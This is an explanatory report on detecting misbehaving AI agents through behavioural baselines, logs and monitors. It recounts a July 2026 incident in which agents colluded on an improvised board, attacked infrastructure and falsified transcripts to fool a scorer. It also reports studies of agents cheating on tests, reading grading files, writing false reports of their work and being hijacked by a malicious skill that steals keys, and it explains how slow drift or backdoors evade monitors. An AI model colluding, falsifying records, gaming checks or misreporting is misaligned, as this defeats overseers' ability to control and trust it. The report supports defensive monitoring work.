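OpenAI's figures on the July incident suggest that agents strayed more often in some circumstances than in others. The hacking test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. During the incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

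(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

METR reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. The share that no model had solved is smaller, and some of those unsolved tasks may still be possible, so agents may have reached some of the accepted answers by other routes.

Most agents with unsolved tasks probably didn't misbehave, despite the factor of 47. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, while OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands. If there were 20,000 agents and OpenAI spread the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. Even if every agent on the board came from that group, nearly three in four of the group stayed off it. An alert on every agent with an unsolved task would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Presence on the board was a much better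 predictor of joining the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when they were allowed to generate more reasoning text while working on a problem. Persistence itself may lead agents astray, or agents with more time may have more chances to come across the board. OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

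The third circumstance was the software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of a commercial product instead of the lighter ones used for research. OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its coding agent, in another. It changed the harness and the instructions together, so either could be responsible. It also gives no absolute rates, and a fall from 20% to 0.2%, for instance, would still leave 20 compromises in 10,000 runs. Still, a difference this large means that a defender can't judge an agent by its model alone.

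### Forecasting the circumstances instead of the act

A defender may therefore be better able to forecast when an agent is likely to leave its bounds than what it will do once it has. Security practitioners interviewed for ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* hold a similar view. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, says the risk rises dramatically when somebody gives an agent a long task with hard goals and walks away. Korman has a product to sell, but OpenAI's figures support his claim.

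Experiments on coding agents show that even small changes in circumstances can affect what an agent does. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function had to recognise palindromes regardless of punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts. Adding a sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all seven models tested. Agents had originally been instructed to follow the specification, but also told that a task was accepted when all tests passed, so some of the "cheating" may have been a reasonable reading of unclear instructions.

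| Change in the agent's circumstances | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of loosest instructions (GPT-5, Zhong and colleagues) | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and call for a person (GPT-5, Zhong and colleagues) | 54% | 9% |
| Sentence giving the specification priority (seven models, Ozer and Nti) | 0% to 100%, depending on the model | 0% |

Ozer and Nti also told some agents that they had failed repeatedly or faced a shutdown, and told others that a human auditor would review every change. None of these messages had a reliable effect on cheating. Asking the model about its intentions didn't reliably predict its behaviour either. GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers put hypothetical dilemmas to it.

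A forecast that works for one kind of task may also fail for another. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, and most of the assignments included a planted opportunity to cheat. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, but each agent's rate varied widely between categories. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on software repairs but cheated in every attempt at creative writing. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and 100% of professional assignments such as client reports.

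OpenAI also calculated its own figures after the incident, from a single evaluation, when it already knew what to look for, which makes them weaker as forecasts. The agents ran without the safeguards of a commercial product, and METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to one internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. A fair test would use task difficulty, reasoning effort and harness to pick out risky runs before they started, and then count how many of those runs went wrong.

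Nobody in an office labels the unsolvable tasks in advance, but some are easy to recognise as blocked, such as when the invoice agent finds that a purchase order is missing or a database has stopped responding. A monitor could examine those runs more closely without predicting what the agent will do next. Researchers are also looking for signs of trouble inside the model. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to identify a pattern of internal activity that strengthens as a task goes badly. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the steps before a model cheated. In one of the three models, GPT-OSS-20B, it distinguished runs that cheated from runs that succeeded honestly, but not from runs that failed honestly, so an alarm based on it would also go off for an agent that was only stuck.

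## How is a baseline for an agent built, scored and kept up to date?

A defender can use hard tasks and blocked routes to choose which runs to examine more closely, but also needs a baseline to notice when a run has gone wrong. Software builds the baseline from logs of the agent's actions by turning them into numbers and learning the usual range of each number. It then scores each new session by how far its numbers fall outside those ranges, combines the scores and passes the most unusual sessions to a reviewer. A session is one continuous piece of work, which may include several requests, or prompts, from a user.

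### Logging who did what

Every log entry has to connect an action to the agent that took it, the user the agent was working for and the session in which it happened. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* reports that Salesforce's early logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so the security team could not tell a heavy user from a compromised agent. To fix this, the team had engineers replace free-text debugging messages with structured events, which have fixed fields for the user, agent and action.

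Sharif's *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (2026) proposes a common format for such events. Each event has a time, a running number, identifiers for the agent and the system it runs on, and details such as the tool's name and arguments. It also has a digest (a short code calculated from the data) of the agent's previous event, so a deleted entry breaks the chain. The mandatory fields do not include the user or the session, which looks like an omission given Salesforce's experience, though a company could add them to the details. The format is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, has not endorsed.

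Short-lived agents are especially hard to trace. A software company's security chief gave Pogorelec the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic without knowing which agent produced it. In a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 professionals, reported in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's whole path from the first instruction to the outcome. Salt Labs is part of a company that sells security for agents. Even a complete log helps only if nobody has falsified it.

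### Choosing what to measure

A feature is a number that software calculates from the log. Salesforce's main features describe access to data, including how often the agent calls the database in a session, what share of the available data it reads, how rarely agents access the fields it reads, and whether those fields hold personal information. For an agent that makes payments, Sharif suggests measuring how concentrated the payments are among recipients, for example with the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of the recipients' shares. If the invoice agent pays four suppliers equally, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one supplier's share rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, the index rises to 0.52. A monitor could also record whether the agent has ever paid a given bank account before.

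A feature that makes sense for monitoring people can be useless for monitoring agents. Salesforce's team scored the complexity of database queries, expecting that somebody stealing data would write complicated ones. But on this platform the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected how each agent had been designed, and the team dropped it. Counts of calls and of how often an agent accessed sensitive data worked better. The team also stopped combining several tables of logs to add context to each query, which cut the model's retraining time by two thirds.

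### Scoring a session

The simplest score is the number of standard deviations between a session and the average. If *x* is the session's value, *μ* the average and *σ* the standard deviation, then

score = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose an agent reads an average of 12 customer records per session, with a standard deviation of 3, and an employee in the same department averages 40, with a standard deviation of 30. Each of them then reads 60 in one session.

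| | Average | Standard deviation | Score for 60 records | Records needed to score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 12 | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| Employee | 40 | 30 | 0.67 | 130 |

The same 60 records are highly unusual for the agent but normal for the employee. Because the agent's habits are narrow, the defender can set its limit at 21 records, whereas the employee could take 129 without reaching a score of 3.

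A score of 16 can occur by chance. It would practically never occur on a bell curve, but the number of records in a session rarely follows one, because most sessions are small and a few are very large. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation, guarantees only that at most 1/*k*² of sessions lie *k* or more standard deviations from the average. For a score of 16 that limit is 1 in 256, so an agent with 1,000 sessions a day could produce almost four such sessions daily without anything being wrong. For a score of 3 the limit is 11%, compared with about 0.3% on a bell curve. A defender should choose the threshold by checking how often the agent's own past sessions would have crossed it.

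The average and the standard deviation are estimates, and poor ones at first. Salesforce's speakers told security teams to expect many false alarms during a new agent's first 14 days or so. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting data for two to four weeks. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* points out that no published study has worked out the best collection period for different kinds of agent. The period should probably depend on the number of sessions as well as the number of days. An agent that runs once a day has 14 sessions after a fortnight, and a standard deviation estimated from 14 sessions is typically off by about 20%, even if the data follow a bell curve. An agent that runs a thousand times a day has enough sessions within hours, but they don't show how it behaves at the end of a month.

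### Combining scores and passing them on

One feature on one occasion is seldom conclusive, so products combine several. Sharif gives an invented example of an agent for an online shop. The agent normally pays around $40, uses the same payment method 95% of the time and takes eight actions a minute, 40% of which are payments. After a prompt injection, it tries to pay $5,000 to a new recipient by an unusual method, 15 times in 30 seconds. The method alone would be weak evidence, since the agent uses something other than its usual method 5% of the time. But the recipient is also new, the rate of activity has almost quadrupled and every action is now a payment, so the combined score triggers a recommendation to suspend the agent. This attack is easy to detect because it changes nearly every feature at once.

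Sharif's combined score for a single event runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest departure seen while the software was building the baseline. This makes scores easy to compare between agents, but it hides differences between departures larger than that. If the agent in the table had never read more than 21 records, sessions with 60 and 6,000 records would both get the maximum score for that feature.

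Salesforce instead compares each session with three baselines, one for the user, one for the agent and one for the customer organisation. A session that departs from all three gets a higher priority than one that departs from only one. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* calls a departure from all three nearly impossible by chance, but this depends on the three being independent. Suppose each baseline flags 1% of harmless sessions. All three would flag the same harmless session one time in a million if the flags were independent, and 10,000 times in a million if they always occurred together. The three baselines are applied to the same session, and a legitimate year-end export could easily be unusual for the employee, the agent and the company. The true rate must lie between these two figures, and a company could measure it from its own records.

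Averaging over many sessions helps detect changes too small to notice in any one of them. If the agent's average rises from 12 records to 14, a typical session scores only 0.67. But if the sessions are independent, the average of 100 sessions has a standard deviation of 3/√100 = 0.3, so an average of 14 scores 6.7.

AWS advises investigating drops in performance automatically, sending unusual behaviour to a person, and escalating anything relevant to security immediately, because staff start to ignore anomalies when they all arrive with the same urgency.

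### Salesforce's system

Salesforce runs the best-documented system of this kind for agents, though the documentation is a third party's notes on the transcript of a March 2026 talk. The speakers, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, described monitoring 55,000 customer organisations, with more than 12,000 active agents and about 1.8 million prompts a day. The monitor uses records of what the agents did, such as their tool calls and the data they accessed. It does not read the prompts, because they belong to the customers.

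The software updates its baselines overnight and compares each session with the previous day's baselines, so an alert arrives 12 to 24 hours after the event. The team chose a simple method that measures how far a session is from the baseline, accepting that a more complex detector might have caught more. A second language model receives the feature values behind each alert and explains in ordinary English what was unusual. The team judged that such an explanation would be accurate for a simple method but not for a deep neural network.

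The system produces fewer than 30 alerts a day, or less than one per agent every 400 days, which a security team can handle. The ratio of prompts to alerts is about 60,000 to 1. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* calls this a signal-to-noise ratio, but it doesn't measure how many alerts were correct or how many attacks the system missed. If 100 of the day's prompts led to harm, 30 alerts could catch at most 30% of them, even if every alert were right. If only three did, at least 27 of the 30 alerts would be false. The speakers also recommended tuning a detector until it produces the number of alerts a team wants. Any detector can get down to 30 a day if its threshold is high enough, so the figure partly reflects how many alerts Salesforce's analysts can investigate. At the time of the talk, the team was still reviewing past alerts to record which had been correct.

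Salesforce plans to score sessions as they run and automatically stop any that cross a threshold the notes describe as "statistically impossible". A high score guarantees little about how improbable a session is, so the company would need to set that threshold from experience. It intends to test the system first by having its own staff attack agents in a controlled environment, and to tune the detector on the results. These tests should show whether the detector catches the attacks those staff think of.

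### Adding a language model that reads the session

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, introduced as a private preview in September 2026, also starts with statistics. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, fast statistical and machine-learning models scan all sessions and pick out the unusual ones. In the second, a language model reads each of those sessions and decides whether it is a threat. The third examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments when a case needs closer study.

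Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a company whose agent has a tool for listing inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, moving further down the list until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Every call succeeds and none breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the session because it contains many repetitive calls. The language model then reads the exchange, identifies systematic copying of the catalogue, and reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%. Its recommendations include limiting or blocking that user's access to the tool.

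A purely statistical system could have flagged the same session, but an analyst would have had to interpret the numbers. However, an employee doing a stocktake might make exactly the same request, and the language model can tell the two apart only if the session or the company's rules contain something that distinguishes them. Google Cloud's overview gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often a finding with a stated probability of 95% is right. Google is working on a way for customers to describe in plain language what counts as an anomaly in their business and to check the new rule against past traffic, which would help in the stocktake case.

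The layers save money, since the expensive model processes only a fraction of the traffic, and they reduce false alarms. If the first layer flags 5% of harmless sessions and the model wrongly confirms one in ten of those, only 0.5% of harmless sessions reach an analyst. But the model can't catch harmful sessions that the first layer misses. If the first layer flags 80% of harmful sessions and the model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 72%.

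Google's and Salesforce's systems also differ on privacy. Google's works only if the company logs the text of prompts and responses, while Salesforce's works without those logs. Reading the prompt lets the monitor compare an action with the request behind it, but it also means collecting any confidential information users type. Both systems run their analysis outside the agent's live work, so neither slows the agent down. An application can fetch Google's findings and block later tool calls, but by then part of the catalogue may already be gone.

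### How many companies have a baseline

Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, published a survey in November 2026 of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to the trade publication IT Brew. Abnormal AI's announcement reports that 46% said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective.

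Other answers in the same survey are harder to reconcile. 87% of respondents said that baselining was mostly or fully operational in their organisation, and about 72% said they were better prepared to spot unusual behaviour by software identities than by people. This may be partly because software identities include accounts that run the same backup every night, which are much easier to describe than an agent. Coverage probably matters too. Pogorelec reports that 76.2% of respondents kept baselines for user sign-ins but only about half did for agents, and an organisation with no baseline for its agents could hardly call itself effective. All these figures are respondents' opinions of their own work, and the survey does not measure whether their baselines detect unusual behaviour. Abnormal AI also gains if customers feel unprepared.

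Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many organisations don't have a proper inventory of their agents or a named owner for each one. If an agent has no owner, a security analyst who receives an alert about it has nobody to ask what the agent is for or when it last changed.

### When normal behaviour changes

An agent's normal behaviour changes whenever the company running it switches to a new model version, rewords the instructions, adds a tool or takes on more customers. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends updating the baseline regularly so that recent data replace old data, using about a week of data for agents still under development and a month or more for stable ones.

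If a baseline is continually updated, an attack can become part of it. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in security logs, concludes from earlier research that statistical baselines are good at catching sudden departures but may lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists and becomes part of the norm. This is a problem for AWS's schedule, which uses the shortest history for the agents that change most often.

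Suppose the number of records the agent reads per session rises by one each week. A typical session never scores above 0.33 when measured against the week before. After half a year the agent reads 38 records per session instead of 12, which would have scored 8.7 against the original baseline. The growth might reflect a busier department, or somebody might be using the agent to copy the customer database, and the weekly baseline raises no alert in either case.

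Sharif calls a deliberate shift of this kind baseline poisoning and proposes keeping two baselines, one covering the last 24 hours and one covering 90 days. The 90-day baseline helps less if it also moves forward each day, because it will already contain much of the rise, and the rise will have widened its range. An average session in the example would then score only about 1.3. But the averages of the two baselines would differ by about six records, which is far too much to be chance across hundreds of sessions. Sharif treats such a gap as a signal in itself, which seems the more useful part of the proposal. A fixed copy of a reviewed baseline would show the rise even more clearly.

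None of this shows whether a change is legitimate. A record of the company's own changes helps most directly. Sharif would require a signed event for every new model version, software update or other deployment, so that a sudden shift without a preceding event raises an alert. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how a company can prepare for a change of model. Staff run a fixed set of test tasks several times on each version, store the results with the model and prompt versions, and hold back the new version if the difference exceeds a set limit. The same tests could supply a provisional baseline for the new version and so shorten the noisy period after each release.

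A deployment record does not always distinguish legitimate changes from compromises. If a provider alters a hosted model without announcing it, the company has nothing to log, and the legitimate change will look like a compromise. A malicious tool update may also go through the proper release process with a valid signature. The defender can then see from the record when the behaviour changed, but may wrongly conclude that the change was approved.

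New tools cause a problem for baselines that count calls to each tool. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that describes each run by how often the agent called each of the tools that appeared in the training data. If the agent uses only tools that were absent from those data, every count is zero, and the run looks the same as one in which the agent did nothing. The paper also tests a description that uses ten features that don't depend on tool names, such as the length of the run, the variety of tools and the share of calls that appear to write data. These features can still be calculated after a tool is replaced, but their old normal ranges may no longer apply.

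Analysts' verdicts can also feed into retraining. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) is a tool that compares prompts with stored examples of good and bad tasks. Users mark each alert as true or false, the software proposes a revised set of examples, and the old and new sets go through the same test before any switch. This guards against an update that makes detection worse without anyone noticing. The test set had only 100 artificial prompts, half of them harmless, so it could miss a decline in detecting anything those prompts don't cover.

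### Comparing an agent with its peers

Comparing an agent with similar agents shows whether they share a change in behaviour, which the agent's own history cannot show. If forty invoice agents run on the same model and only one begins to read far more records, a model update is an unlikely cause. If all forty change on the same morning, an update is the first thing to check, though an attacker who compromised something they all share could cause the same change. Sharif proposes that a recognised authority certify which agents belong to a group, because a compromised agent could otherwise claim to belong to a group with looser limits.

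Salesforce's customers build their agents separately, so there are no ready-made groups for comparison. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), the abstract of a later talk by one of the two Salesforce speakers, describes a trial that found groups automatically. It used more than 30 features from system logs, including network addresses, keywords in database queries and warnings from the model's own safety filters. The trial grouped the agents with k-means clustering, which assigns each agent to the group with the nearest average and recalculates the averages until they settle. Agents that differed strongly from the rest were worth checking for misuse or excess permissions. This kind of comparison can work for an agent with little history of its own, but it can also flag an agent merely because its job is unusual.

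Another way to separate change from compromise is to check whether the new behaviour makes sense for the software. *MCPShield* (2026) does this for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model compares a tool's recent behaviour with a baseline and scores the drift from 1 to 5. The model is instructed to give high scores only when behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects, such as reading sensitive files or asking for access keys. Contact with a new web address is not enough for a high score. This should prevent many false alarms after ordinary updates, but the tool's supplier usually writes its description too, and conflicts are harder to identify when the description is vague.

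### Judging a session by its task

Much of what looks like erratic behaviour in an agent comes from differences between the tasks people give it. For example, the agent that reads 12 records on average might answer a question about a customer in 90% of sessions and write a report on a whole sales region in the other 10%.

| Baseline | Average | Standard deviation | Score for 60 records |
|---|---|---|---|
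| All sessions together | 12 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Customer questions | 7 | 2 | 26.5 |
| Regional reports | 57 | 5 | 0.6 |

A session with 60 records is borderline against the combined baseline. If the monitor is told the task, it can compare the session with that task's own baseline, where 60 records is either quite normal or far outside the usual range. Separate baselines also cope better with legitimate changes in how often each task is run. If the company begins to order twice as many regional reports, the combined average rises but neither of the separate averages does.

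To use this, the monitor needs the assignment as well as the action. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that opens a file. The log records this, but only the assignment can show whether the agent had a reason to open it.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) turns this idea into a definition of drift. Each task has a set of reference runs that would carry it out faithfully, and drift begins at the step where the agent's run can no longer match any of them. An invoice agent, for instance, might have two references, the usual five calls and a shorter run that hands the invoice to a member of staff. If the agent reads the email, the purchase order and the supplier's record, and then changes the supplier's bank account, it departs from both references at the fourth step, even if it then schedules the payment and writes the entry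 in the accounts as usual. The paper notes that an agent may return to its proper task for a while and then leave it again, so a monitor should not cancel an alert just because the next few steps look normal.

Writing the references is the hard part. A company can do it for invoices because it already has a procedure. For a request such as "find out why sales are down", nobody could list all the acceptable runs in advance, so any agent that found a good approach missing from the list would count as drifting.

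### Narrowing the agent's role

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by giving each agent a narrower job. If it replaces the agent in the last table with two, one for customer questions and one for regional reports, each has a tight baseline from the start and the monitor no longer has to infer the task. Some limits can then become fixed rules. An agent that answers questions about single customers should never need 60 records, so the system can refuse a request for that many instead of scoring it afterwards. Salesforce sells policies like this that can block an agent's unusually large queries or its access to sensitive fields as they happen.

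Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv recommends the same approach in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*. An agent that tries to act outside its scope should be stopped or made to wait until somebody decides whether to permit the action. A fixed rule doesn't drift, even when activity increases slowly. But the company has to revise the rule when the job changes, and it has more agents to list, own and update. It also gives up some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

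## Can a monitor rely on the agent's own record of its actions?

Every baseline starts from a log, and for most agents the harness writes that log. If the log omits or misstates an action, the monitor scores a session that differs from the real one.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an omission. An agent has to list the invented references in a bibliography that also contains real ones. It has a skill, which is a folder of instructions, documents and helper scripts for one type of task. An attacker has added an instruction to the skill that tells the agent to run a certain script before it reports. The script sends the user's private keys, which give access to other computers, to an outside server, and then runs the check that the task expects. The trace contains a single command that finished without an error, but the operating system's record shows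 that the script opened a private key and connected to the outside server.

A defender could look for this theft in four places:

| Record | What it shows of this run | What it omits | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The request and the agent's final report | Most of the agent's actions | The agent, which writes the report |
| Harness's trace | One command, completed successfully | What the script did | Anyone who controls the harness or its log files |
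| Operating system and network | Every file the script opened and every host it contacted | Why the agent ran the script | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine that keeps the record |
| Model's written reasoning | Probably a plan to run the script because the skill requires it | Anything the model doesn't know about the script | The model, which writes it, and the provider, which may shorten or withhold it |

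### The conversation

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their traces in 5,851 sessions from real software developers. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. A low percentage is expected because the reports are short. The median report made four claims, and the median session had 59 actions. They matched each claim to at most one action, so even a flawless report of that length could cover only about 7% of the actions in such a session.

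False claims are a more serious problem than short reports. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a request to merge its code when it had only inspected an automated build and read some workflow files. A language model judged that the traces did not support 35.3% of claims. The researchers draw no conclusion from this figure because they agreed with only 56% of the 99 verdicts they checked by hand, and most of the model's errors favoured the agent.

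Reports may also be less faithful when an agent changes course. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how well the order of actions in a report fitted the agent's stated plan, then subtracted how well it fitted the trace. The resulting score rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), so the reports increasingly resembled plans that the agents had abandoned. But part of the rise follows from how the score is defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the trace contains the whole plan, so a report can't fit the plan better than it fits the trace.

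Developers notice some false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems Tang and colleagues found between agents and developers in 20,574 coding sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) explains that Tang and colleagues identified these errors from developers' corrections, so they would have missed false reports that nobody challenged.

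### The trace

The harness records each tool call in a trace as the agent makes it. If the model misremembers its work and writes a wrong summary, the trace doesn't change, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could use it to check the reports. But each entry covers only the agent's request and the result. In one honest run of the bibliography task, the agent wrote and ran a short program, which the trace records as one action. The operating system's record shows that the program connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

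Some logs also leave out details that determine an action's effect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined a draft standard for agent identity from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group. The draft's minimum log fields include the action an agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient. If the invoice agent's log met only this minimum, it would show that the agent made a payment but not which account received it.

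### The operating system and the network

A program has to make a system call to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. AgentSpy therefore runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine where it can record the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. It begins recording once the environment is ready and stops before collecting the results. It leaves out frequent calls that name no file, program or host, such as those that manage memory.

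A record of system calls shows what happened but not why. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that tools which watch only these calls lack the context to tell a harmless task from a malicious one. For instance, opening a private key is normal if the user has asked the agent to log in to another computer.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to restore the missing context. Their software labels each exchange with the model, and the core of the operating system attaches that label to the resulting processes, files and network connections. An investigator can use the label to trace a suspicious connection back to the exchange that led to it, even if another program made the connection much later. The recording slowed the system by less than 8% on average.

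Monitoring the operating system is less useful when an agent works mainly through remote services. If the invoice agent pays suppliers through an encrypted connection to a payment provider, a record of files and hosts looks the same whether the money goes to the right account or the wrong one. Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on tasks where agents worked mostly with local files and scripts, which suit this method better.

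### Obligations and prohibitions

AgentSpy checks obligations, which are things a run should do, such as follow the guidance that comes with the task, and prohibitions, which are things it must never do, such as read a private key. These correspond to what theorists call liveness and safety properties. A developer can't be sure that an agent has failed to meet an obligation until the run ends, and there may be several acceptable ways to meet it, so AgentSpy reports a score for the developer to interpret. A single system call can break a prohibition, so AgentSpy raises an alert when one does.

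A run can pass a check on whether the agent followed its guidance and fail a check on whether it obeyed its prohibitions, as happened when the agent ran the key-stealing script. An agent may also ignore its guidance without breaking any prohibition.

To check obligations, AgentSpy lists the commands, files and hosts in each run and counts how often the agent used each one. It measures how much of the skill the agent used, and how similar repeated runs are. For two runs *a* and *b*, the similarity of their hosts is

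sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*pₐ*(*r*), *p_b*(*r*)) / Σ max(*pₐ*(*r*), *p_b*(*r*))

Here *pₐ*(*r*) is host *r*'s share of all the connections in run *a*, and the sums cover every host in either run. Suppose one run connects to Crossref 10 times and to another database twice, and a second run connects to them 20 and 4 times. The shares are the same, so the similarity is 1. If a third run divides its connections equally between the two databases, its similarity to the first is (1/2 + 1/6) / (5/6 + 1/2) = 0.5. AgentSpy calculates similarity for commands and files in the same way and averages the three results.

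### How alike repeated runs are

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark in which each task comes with skills and automatic tests. They ran each task three times with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. All three models used the same harness, OpenAI's Codex, so differences in their results came from the models.

They then compared sets of three runs of the same task with mixed sets, in which one or two of the runs came from a different task. The runs in the same-task set were more alike in 92.2% of comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for same-task sets and 0.30 for mixed ones.

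This was a fairly easy test, because the other runs came from the task whose guidance differed most from the original task's. A compromised run may be much closer to a normal one. The key-stealing script adds only a few commands, one or more files and one host to an otherwise normal run. The average of 0.60 also shows that uncompromised runs of the same task differ considerably, so a small addition could easily fall within the normal range. A rule against reading private keys would catch the script however much the runs vary.

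### What the tests did not notice

AgentSpy also revealed behaviour in successful runs that the benchmark's tests had missed. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers independently inspected AgentSpy's reports on these runs and disagreed about two of the 88.

| Finding | Combinations (of 88) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
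| of which reading the files used for grading | 6 | 7% |
| Result reached without the guidance | 15 | 17% |

The unrelated activity also included contacting services the task did not call for (8 combinations) and exploring the surrounding system (5), and some combinations showed more than one kind. Of the three models, only DeepSeek V4 Flash read the grading files, in six of its 27 combinations (22%). In two combinations, it ran the benchmark's own solution script instead of working out the answer.

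The researchers flagged a combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs may be lower than these figures. Flagged behaviour is also not necessarily misconduct. In one run of the bibliography task, the unrelated activity was a web search for the suspicious references. The task had not asked for this, but it is a sensible way to check whether a reference exists. "Without the guidance" includes cases where the agent read the main instructions but skipped some of the other files. When an agent's purpose was unclear, the researchers also consulted the trace, so even they needed more than the operating system's record.

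### Which attack AgentSpy missed

For the security test, Bühler and colleagues chose one attack from each of five categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. In each case a malicious skill directed the agent to a harmful script. They used an older model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, because earlier research had found it vulnerable to such attacks. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in all.

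AgentSpy applied general rules against reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts that the task did not need. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of these 18, a recall of 78%, and raised no alert in the 32 runs where the agent did not carry out the attack.

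All four misses were backdoors. The script added an attacker's server to the project's settings. Those settings were in the workspace the agent was allowed to change, and the agent did not contact the server during the run, so no single system call broke a rule. The change would do harm only if the agent later sent the project's code to that server. Bühler and colleagues suggest a special rule for tasks that give the agent no reason to add a server, but somebody would have to think of that rule in advance, as with signatures.

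The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but there were only 32 harmless runs, covering five tasks. If the true false positive rate were 9%, that many runs would still produce no alerts about one time in twenty. Bühler and colleagues also found no significant slowdown from the recording, but with ten runs in each condition they could have detected only a large one.

### The model's written reasoning

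An agent's reasoning can show the purpose of its actions, which system calls do not, but many defenders cannot read it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning in only 11.5% of the developer sessions they studied. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests it was summarised. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers encrypt the reasoning they return. Even the full text may not match the process that produced the answer. In the example of the stolen keys, the reasoning would contain nothing incriminating if the model never opened the script.

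In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents' reasoning was unusually informative. METR and Redwood Research's chief scientist found that agents discussed falsifying their records quite openly and didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning. One agent wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might be less open.

### The altered transcripts of July 2026

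METR and Redwood's chief scientist examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. At least 96 (about 7%) contained tool calls that the agent had falsified. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot. In these cases, the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read the transcripts. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsifications.

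OpenAI also describes agents trying to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors "ultimately see". Like METR, it found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

The two statements conflict unless OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received. Neither account explains how the two records are related. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the investigation's scope.

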